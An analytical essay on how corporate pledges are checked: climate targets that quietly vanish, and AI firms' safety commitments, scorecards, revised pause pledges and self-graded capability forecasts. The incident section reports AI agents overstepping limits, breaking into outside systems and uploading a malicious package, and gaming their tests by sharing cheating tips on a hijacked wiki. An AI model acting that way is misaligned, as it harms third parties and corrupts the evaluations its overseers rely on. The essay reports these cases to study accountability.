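All 88 companies that missed their targets had told CDP so. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 2020 from 78 of them, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. Sixteen used words such as "failed" or "missed", while the other ten left readers to compare the target with the result. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them.

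Journalists supplied little of the missing information. The researchers found news coverage of 48 successes and three failures, but no coverage of targets that had disappeared. They searched headlines for keywords, so they may have missed articles that mentioned a failure further down.

To see whether companies were penalised for missing their targets, the study compared them with companies that met theirs, before and after the results came out. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. It also generally had no significant effect on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which agencies sell to investors as a measure of corporate responsibility, except that the rating agency MSCI gave lower environmental scores to companies that missed unambitious targets.

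With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a modest penalty. But the researchers did rule out some other explanations. Investors had not already reacted to reports that companies were behind schedule, and the results were similar when the researchers dropped industries that the pandemic hit hard or looked only at high-emission industries.

Companies gained more from announcing the targets in the first place. Announcements improved the long-term tone of environmental coverage and raised environmental scores from both rating agencies in the study. News outlets covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' results. The agencies and the media appear to have rewarded companies for having a target and largely ignored whether they met it. That gives a company good reason to announce a target even if it doubts it will succeed.

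Investors may be more attentive than this suggests. Jiang and colleagues found no significant share price reaction to announcements, but they could date the announcements of only 90 companies. *Corporate Green Pledges* uses a larger set of announcements, collected from news articles about US companies, and finds that pledges raise share prices and predict sizable falls in emissions. Many companies therefore probably act on their pledges, but the pledges that make the news may not be typical. Aldy and colleagues used a language model to search three major US newspapers for emissions targets, and it found them at 27 companies. Another 301 companies in those newspapers' environmental coverage also had targets, according to the companies' own documents.

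#### Candid companies drew the bad press

The three missed targets that reached the news belonged to FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, which had all acknowledged the failure in their own reports. If journalists had randomly picked three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, there would be about a 2% chance that all three would be among the 26 that acknowledged it. The three companies were also large, which may have made them more newsworthy whether or not they admitted failing.

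After articles about their missed targets, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2% over about ten trading days, relative to what would be predicted from the market. Shareholders submitted environmental proposals to both companies the following year. Two cases can't show that the articles caused the falls, since other news may have moved the shares. But if such coverage does hurt companies, they can avoid the harm by dropping a target without comment instead of admitting failure.

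This is the opposite of unravelling, because the audience mostly drew no conclusion from silence, so a company that had missed its target could expect to do better by saying nothing. Others also lost useful information when a company stayed silent. When FedEx explained that a shortage of sustainable aviation fuel had held it back, articles about the problem followed, and other companies could learn from them.

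### Targets for 2025 and 2030

Companies have continued to change their targets before the deadline. Aldy and colleagues built a database from the public documents of nearly 3,000 US-listed companies from 2000 to 2024. Of those that had announced an emissions target, 83% had revised at least one before it fell due. About 42% of the revisions made the target less ambitious, 15% made it more ambitious and 44% left its level unchanged, though these may have changed the deadline or the emissions covered. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the number of companies with targets fell from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024.

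A voluntary questionnaire like CDP's can miss many companies with targets. Of the companies in the database or CDP's data that had targets in 2023, 58% appeared only in the database. CDP covered a much larger share in the early 2010s, when many companies in the study of 2020 targets announced theirs, but a similar study of 2030 targets would also need data from company documents. In June 2026, CDP announced that the private equity firm Permira was taking a majority stake in its disclosure services.

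Companies have started to acknowledge trouble meeting later deadlines. Walmart said in its 2025 report that it would probably miss its 2025 target. In the same year, PepsiCo moved its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050, so nobody will be able to judge whether it met the new target until 2050.

According to a Conference Board analysis published in July 2026, 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, but many of them were not cutting emissions.

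| Emissions covered by the target | Companies with flat or rising emissions, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Scope 1 (direct) | 58% |
| Scope 2 (purchased energy) | 40% |
| Scope 3 (value chain) | 62% |

Tonello cautions that these figures do not prove a company will miss its target. A company may have made most of its cuts before 2021, or have an intensity target it can meet while its total emissions grow. The pandemic was also still reducing some companies' activity in 2021, which makes later years look worse by comparison. But only 24% of the sustainability executives The Conference Board polled were confident about most of their targets.

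Other analyses reach very different conclusions. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) cites the accounting firm PwC's review of CDP data, which found that nearly 85% of companies had kept or strengthened their targets and that two-thirds were on track. But according to Changemakr, the consulting firm Accenture had found only 16% on track.

The gap is probably due largely to how each firm defined "on track" and which companies it studied. Suppose a company promises to halve its emissions between 2020 and 2030 and has cut them by 20% by 2025. It is behind a straight-line path, which would require a 25% cut by then, but it may reasonably call itself on track if it plans to close its dirtiest plant in 2028. PwC's figure also comes from companies that chose to answer CDP, which may be doing better than the rest.

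Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 governments and companies, found that 92% had kept the same or a similar type of target since the previous year. Its closer look at the 50 largest listed companies found that more were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Some had narrowed the emissions covered or had begun to describe a commitment as an aspiration. Forecasting only whether these companies would "still have a net-zero target" would have missed such changes.

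### Outside assurance

Many companies now hire an outside firm, such as an accountant or an engineering consultancy, to check their sustainability figures, a service called *assurance*. The firm reviews the company's data, methods and calculations against a reporting standard. In 2024 about seven in ten S&P 500 companies had assurance for their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and more than half had it for Scope 3, according to Tonello.

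The company normally chooses and pays the assurer, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules, so assurance is not strictly independent verification. A large accounting firm is bound by professional rules, but it also wants the company to hire it again.

Most assurance is also less thorough than a financial audit. In a *limited* assurance engagement, the assurer mainly interviews staff, looks for unusual figures and checks a few records. It then states that it found nothing to suggest that the report is materially wrong. In a *reasonable* assurance engagement, which is comparable to a financial audit, the assurer tests the company's internal controls and checks more of the underlying records. It then states that, in its opinion, the figures are materially correct. If a company left a diesel depot out of its total, the report might pass a limited check as long as the total looked plausible.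 An assurer who traced fuel invoices back to individual sites would be more likely to notice the omission.

It is hard to tell whether assurance makes emissions figures more accurate. Companies that buy it may already keep better records. An assurer may also find old errors and make the company correct them, so companies with assurance can appear to make more mistakes. A convincing test would need random assignment and back-checks, as in Gujarat. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to expect assurance to catch arithmetic errors and missing records, but to be less effective where the company has a strong reason to bias its figures.

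Even perfect assurance of the emissions figures would not have solved the problem of disappeared targets. An assurer can confirm that a company emitted 88,000 tonnes in 2020 without mentioning that it had promised 80,000. To catch the omission, the assurer would have to compare each year's report with earlier promises, and a rule would have to require the company to report the result.

### Reporting duties in the European Union and the United States

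The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive comes closest to such a rule. The companies it covers must describe the dated sustainability targets they have set and their progress towards them, and must obtain assurance for the report. But the EU has narrowed the directive considerably.

In April 2025 the EU delayed the start of reporting by two years for companies that had not yet begun. In February 2026 it adopted a second revision, which limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than 450 million euros in annual turnover. The new thresholds exempt most of the roughly 50,000 companies that the original directive would have covered. Companies above the thresholds must report on financial years that begin in 2027 or later, so many will publish their first reports in 2028. The large listed companies that had already started must continue in the meantime, although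 national governments may exempt those below the new thresholds.

The 2026 revision also dropped a plan to raise the required check from limited to reasonable assurance. It removed companies' duty under a separate law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, to adopt a plan for aligning their business with climate goals.

The United States has no general federal requirement that companies report what became of their climate targets. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, suspended it almost immediately because of lawsuits, and signalled in May 2026 that it intended to rescind it. A California law requires large companies that do business there to disclose their emissions, which is a different duty from reporting the outcome of a target.

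This difference seems to have mattered for 2020 targets. In countries that already required some environmental disclosure, 34% of companies had targets that disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it publicly. They add that companies in less regulated countries may report success more loosely, which would make their record look better than it is. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that disclosure laws make targets disappear, but it gives little reason to think that a general duty to disclose prevents it.

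The EU's rule is more specific, since a covered company with a 2030 target has to report its progress along the way. The company still has a good deal of control, because it decides whether to set a target at all and makes the first assessment of whether climate change is important enough to its business to require detailed reporting. If it replaces a 2030 target with one for 2040, its later reports may give accurate figures on progress towards 2040 but little to help a reader judge whether it met the original target.

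## AI companies' safety pledges scored from their own publications

Most AI safety pledges describe activities that companies carry out in private, such as testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. They are harder to check than a climate target, which comes with a number that anyone can compare with the company's emissions figures. Researchers who want to know whether a company has kept its pledges usually have to start from what it has published.

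### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have staff and outsiders probe their models for dangerous abilities (*red-teaming*), to share safety information with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The companies also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, report on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as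 cancer and climate change.

The three-page text didn't specify how much a company had to do to keep each promise. Companies were to release weights "only when intended", but Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text gave no details on how to make that decision. It also didn't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. The July promises covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Read literally, the July wording let a company skip the tests for any model slightly weaker than the market leader. The White House also created no mechanism for checking what the companies did.

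In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a *safety framework*, a document setting out which risks the company would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do if it found them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that they could choose themselves.

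Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a document. The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scores companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The July 2026 edition reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and advised Mistral to publish a full one.

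### Turning eight promises into 30 indicators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company protects the weights with cybersecurity measures, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

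The researchers then collected blog posts, research papers, technical reports and policies that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company scored one point if its own documents showed that it satisfied the indicator, and zero otherwise.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people awarding points at random, at about the same rate as in the final scores, would agree half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. Disagreement this frequent suggests that a forecasting platform would also struggle to settle questions about these promises.

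OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with 4 (13%). The average was 52%. (The paper also gives averages of 53.3% and 54%, but the company scores it lists average 52.5%.) The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged about 45%.

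Companies scored lower on securing model weights than on any other commitment, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two of the three points each.

### What a zero can mean

A company can score zero because it did nothing, or because it did what it promised but published no evidence. Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic scored on the indicator for a programme to detect insider threats. The scores are equally consistent with Anthropic being the only company that has such a programme and with ten companies having one but only Anthropic disclosing it.

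Companies also have a legitimate reason to say little about security, because details of how they guard their weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they note that at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators, and conclude that the others could probably reveal more without putting their weights at risk. That seems right for basic facts, since confirming that an insider-threat programme exists would tell a thief little. But even if the eleven companies with zeros could have published more, that doesn't show they left their weights unprotected.

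The researchers also concede that companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. They still think it fair to judge companies by their disclosures, because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. Each company can also improve its score by publishing more, since the scoring uses only company documents.

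We can test how much the secrecy problem matters by dropping the three security indicators and recalculating the scores from the other 27.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Weight security only | Without weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | 81% |
| Google | 77% | 33% | 81% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | 74% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 74% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 70% |
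| Average of all 16 | 52% | 17% | 56% |

Google catches up with Anthropic, and Meta with Microsoft, but the average rises by only about four points. Secrecy about security therefore can't explain most of the missing points. Companies have much less reason to hide their models' limitations, for example, and OpenAI lost a point on that too.

### What a point can mean

Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, their best result, but half of the 16 didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues counted the four marking indicators as satisfied for those companies, which gave each of them 13 percentage points without requiring any action. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, so marking was still a relative strength.

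The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Vague wording also made some points easy to earn. The Transformer article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first announcement, quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman on "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that technically met the commitment but excluded important problems, such as tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

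The quality of the work is even harder to score from documents. OpenAI earned a point because its red-teaming covered every risk listed in the commitment. According to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, the company rushed internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. Wang and colleagues excluded journalism from their evidence, so a report like this couldn't lower a score.

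The researchers did catch some exaggeration with this method. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information. They gave Meta credit for public reporting but not for sharing information with other companies or governments, which they took to require more than publication. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. An outsider can therefore correct a company's judgement of its own record if the company has published enough to reveal the mistake.

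Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show success, fit each company's actual business, and require regular public reports. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but note that the page doesn't prove those actions are sufficient.

### Scorecards that also ask the companies

The Future of Life Institute supplements public documents with a questionnaire. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also uses journalism and outside test results. Seven experts grade the companies in six areas and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averages their grades.

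| Company | Overall grade | Answered the 2026 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No |
| xAI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

The 35 questions mainly cover topics on which companies publish little, such as whistleblower protection and internal use of AI. The 2026 edition also asks about financial and other ties between a company and the outsiders who test its models. An answer can fill a gap that would have earned a zero from Wang and colleagues, but it is still a self-report. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

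*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight companies answered for the previous edition. xAI was one of them, but it didn't answer in 2026, when its grade fell from D to F. Whether a company answers is one of the 37 indicators, so not answering directly lowers its score slightly, whereas companies that dropped their climate targets seem to have faced no penalty. Apart from Z.ai, the companies with the four lowest scores were the ones that didn't answer. Companies that do little about safety may also have little to report, so this doesn't show that not answering caused the low grades.

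The two scorecards differ on which company is ahead. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI one point above Anthropic, while the institute's experts put Anthropic first overall and in five of the six areas. The experts also gave Meta a D+, although it had earned two-thirds of the points on the White House commitments. These results are compatible because the institute judged later conduct against a broader and stricter standard. A company can keep most of a set of modest promises and still be badly prepared for severe risks. The experts gave their lowest marks for "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported.

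They also treat missing evidence about model weights differently. Wang and colleagues scored it as zero. The institute decided it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, and looked instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. A forecasting platform faces the same choice when it must either count an unreported climate target as a failure or cancel the question.

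Each approach has a drawback. Wang and colleagues released a justification and sources for every score, so a reader who disagrees can change a zero to a one and recalculate. Nobody outside the institute can do this with its grades, because it keeps the individual experts' marks confidential. However, the institute's experts can mark down a company whose conduct falls short of its impressive documents. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than safety work.

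Scorecards share sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may seem. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence for them, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published frameworks. It also draws on AI Lab Watch, a tracker that Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025. If a company's published framework exaggerates its precautions, all of the scorecards may contain the same error.

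### When the company sets the threshold and runs the test

The safety frameworks promised in Seoul leave nearly every step to the company. To guard against biological weapons, for example, a company first defines a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known pathogen. It then tests each new model, perhaps by asking it difficult laboratory questions or by comparing how well people perform tasks with and without the model's help. Finally, the company decides whether the model has reached that level and needs stronger safeguards.

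A company can get a convenient answer at any of these steps without lying. If the threshold is that a model gives "significant" help, managers can decide that the help they observed was not significant. Testers who make little effort to draw out a model's abilities will also find fewer of them. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers. At xAI, the institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model.

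Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. The company already treated Claude Opus 5.5, released earlier in 2026, as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that its more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

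Mowshowitz's doubt would remain even if Anthropic had tested Mythos 5.2 perfectly. Three successive models might score 40, 45 and 50 on a test where 80 marks the danger line, and the next might score 85. The first three would have been correctly judged to be below the line, but those results would have given no warning of the jump. A well-informed reader's agreement shows that the conclusion seems reasonable to somebody without Anthropic's interests, but only a back-check, meaning a second set of tests, could show whether the first had missed something.

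Companies that judge their own models against safety thresholds sometimes reach conclusions that are unwelcome to them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, as its first model to pose a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The company also said that early evidence of the model's abilities had led it to tighten internal security. However, customers can also take a high danger rating as a sign that a model is powerful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for such frameworks to become mandatory and for outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

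### Pledges to pause, revised in advance

A company that controls its safety framework can rewrite it before a promise becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

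OpenAI gave a similar reason when it revised its framework in April 2025. It reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and make no adjustment that meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm.

The Future of Life Institute says that Google DeepMind and Meta, like these two companies, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers accuse the industry of changing the standards it is judged by.

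The companies' argument has some force. If five developers are equally close to building a dangerous model, one that stops may delay it very little, and may lose the money and influence it could have used to make the others more careful. But competition was already intense when the companies made their promises, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Under the new conditions, the company also decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

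Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause development together. According to the institute, they would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A forecasting question about whether a company had kept such a pledge would therefore have no rules for settling it.

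Readers can at least see these revisions by comparing two versions of a published framework, which is easier than noticing that a climate target has vanished from an annual report. A company may also slow down without a binding promise. Kahn reports that OpenAI said it paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked another company's systems. But outsiders had only OpenAI's word for how much it paused and for how long.

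### Who reveals an incident first

Scorecards and thresholds both depend on companies reporting what went wrong. In the summer of 2026, outsiders got a rare chance to compare what a company had disclosed with what it had left out.

In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, from May to June. OpenAI's disclosure didn't mention these edits. The agents used the site as a message board to share tips for cheating on tests that OpenAI had set them, which may have made some of the company's test results less reliable.

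Outside researchers found the edits in late August, but OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story on 4 September. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. It argued that it had already disclosed similar incidents and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. No US law required disclosure, though European rules may have.

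The lack of a standard is a real problem, because models misbehave in small ways all the time and a company can't publish every case. But it is a weaker excuse for not publishing this one, which involved two months of activity and someone else's website. Two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

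On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. The framework explains which behaviour OpenAI will report and what each report will contain. It is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which cases qualify.

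Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

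These detailed, unflattering reports show that a company will sometimes volunteer bad news. But the conclusion about concealment comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and outsiders can't tell whether the four cases were the only ones. Some of the damage was also in places where other people might have found it, such as DseWiki, which kept a public record of its edits. That gives a company a reason to disclose the damage first. An incident confined to a company's own servers may leave no evidence that outsiders can see.

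Counting publicly known incidents is a poor way to compare companies' safety. Suppose one company has ten serious incidents and reports eight, while another has 20 and reports none, but journalists uncover two. The public record shows eight incidents at the safer company and two at the more dangerous one. A scorecard that deducts marks for each known incident would rank the more dangerous company higher and give both companies a reason to report less.

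## AI companies' forecasts settled by their own measurements

AI companies also forecast what their own models will be able to do. When the date arrives, most of the evidence is in the company's usage logs and code repositories, so outsiders usually learn the result from the company. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met a research goal it had set a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar claim in 2025 about a forecast of how much code AI would write. Both forecasts left important terms undefined.

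### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream in October 2025 that it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

That statement is hard to score. "Plausible" could mean a 20% chance or a 70% chance. If the prediction comes true, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and a 70% forecast gets 0.09. "Intern-level" could describe anything from a system that tidies code to one that runs a small study alone.

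By March 2026 the goal was more specific. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that take a person a few days.

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September 2026, "According to our measurements, we have now reached the goal". The goal was a research intern, which OpenAI defined as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person "a few days".

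As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. One part of the definition, the length of the tasks, had already been public for six months. But the description of the intern had changed from "autonomous" in March to working "under human direction". The two descriptions are compatible, since a human intern also takes instructions and then works alone for a while. The definition doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may have, and a judge would need to know both.

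#### What OpenAI measured

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. OpenAI counted every eight hours that an AI agent spent running as one agent-workday. A researcher who works for eight hours while three agents run the whole time and a fourth runs for about 50 minutes would reach 3.1.

This measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full agent-workday. Kahn nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of research *output* for each day of human work. The true output could be lower, because agents waste some of their time, or higher, because they tend to work faster than people when they succeed.

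Other figures show heavy use. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Staff ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing capacity had also grown. They also asked for technical help less often on one of the main internal channels. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team dropped its sessions to work on other improvements.

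The most relevant evidence is how often the agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, which OpenAI judged using another AI system, an "agentic classifier". OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July.

OpenAI left sessions out of the success rates when the classifier couldn't classify their outcome with certainty. If 100 sessions include 45 clear successes, 15 clear failures and 40 uncertain cases, the reported success rate is 75%, but the true rate could be from 45% to 85%. The same difficulty arose with companies that stopped reporting on their climate targets.

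Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. As they learn what agents do well, success rates can rise without any improvement in the models. The rates can also understate progress if researchers give better models harder tasks.

Over the previous six months, people had intervened to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The written part of OpenAI's announcement gives no success rate for tasks of "a few days", which would be several times as long.

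OpenAI was fairly open about these limits. It called its measurements preliminary, warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than the individual metrics, and noted that people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Its count of "researchers" also included managers and people who build research infrastructure.

In November OpenAI published less flattering results. Without human help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

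OpenAI's claim is probably correct if an intern only has to complete some multi-day tasks with help. If an intern must usually finish them with little help, the published evidence doesn't establish the claim, and the November results count against it. A forecasting platform that settled the question by OpenAI's announcement would have recorded a "yes" without choosing between these readings.

### An outside measure of task length

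METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also measures tasks by how long they take people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is a little over three eight-hour days, which sounds very close to OpenAI's "few days".

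METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the basic method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times per task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $h=27$ and, for illustration, $k=1$, a model would complete 87% of four-hour tasks and 53% of 24-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be less than seven hours.

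A 50% success rate can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always completed around a third, always failed around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in each group could get far more reliable work from the agent than its average suggests.

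METR's results support the idea that AI can do some multi-day research tasks, but they don't settle OpenAI's forecast, because the two organisations measured different things.

| | OpenAI's September claim | METR's 27-hour result |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Agents used by OpenAI's staff | Publicly available models |
| Tasks | Real requests from researchers | Set tasks with checkable answers |
| Human help | Often needed on longer tasks | None during the attempt |
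| Who judged success | OpenAI's classifier | METR |
| Published | 6 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |

The dates matter because models were improving quickly. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If progress was smooth, 27 hours in late November corresponds to about 17 hours in early September. But OpenAI's staff can use models before the public does, which would narrow or reverse the gap.

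METR's tasks favour models because they have generally been self-contained, with clear instructions, while researchers' real requests depend on earlier conversations and unfamiliar code. OpenAI found that its models did worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes more judgement. Its staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI's definition covers only "well-defined" tasks, so it leaves out much of the work that models do worst.

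METR's human times are also longer than an experienced employee would need. The professionals it hires know little about a task beforehand, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone familiar with the project might finish a task rated at 27 hours in much less time.

Outsiders can check METR's analysis because METR publishes much of its data. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed human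 attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

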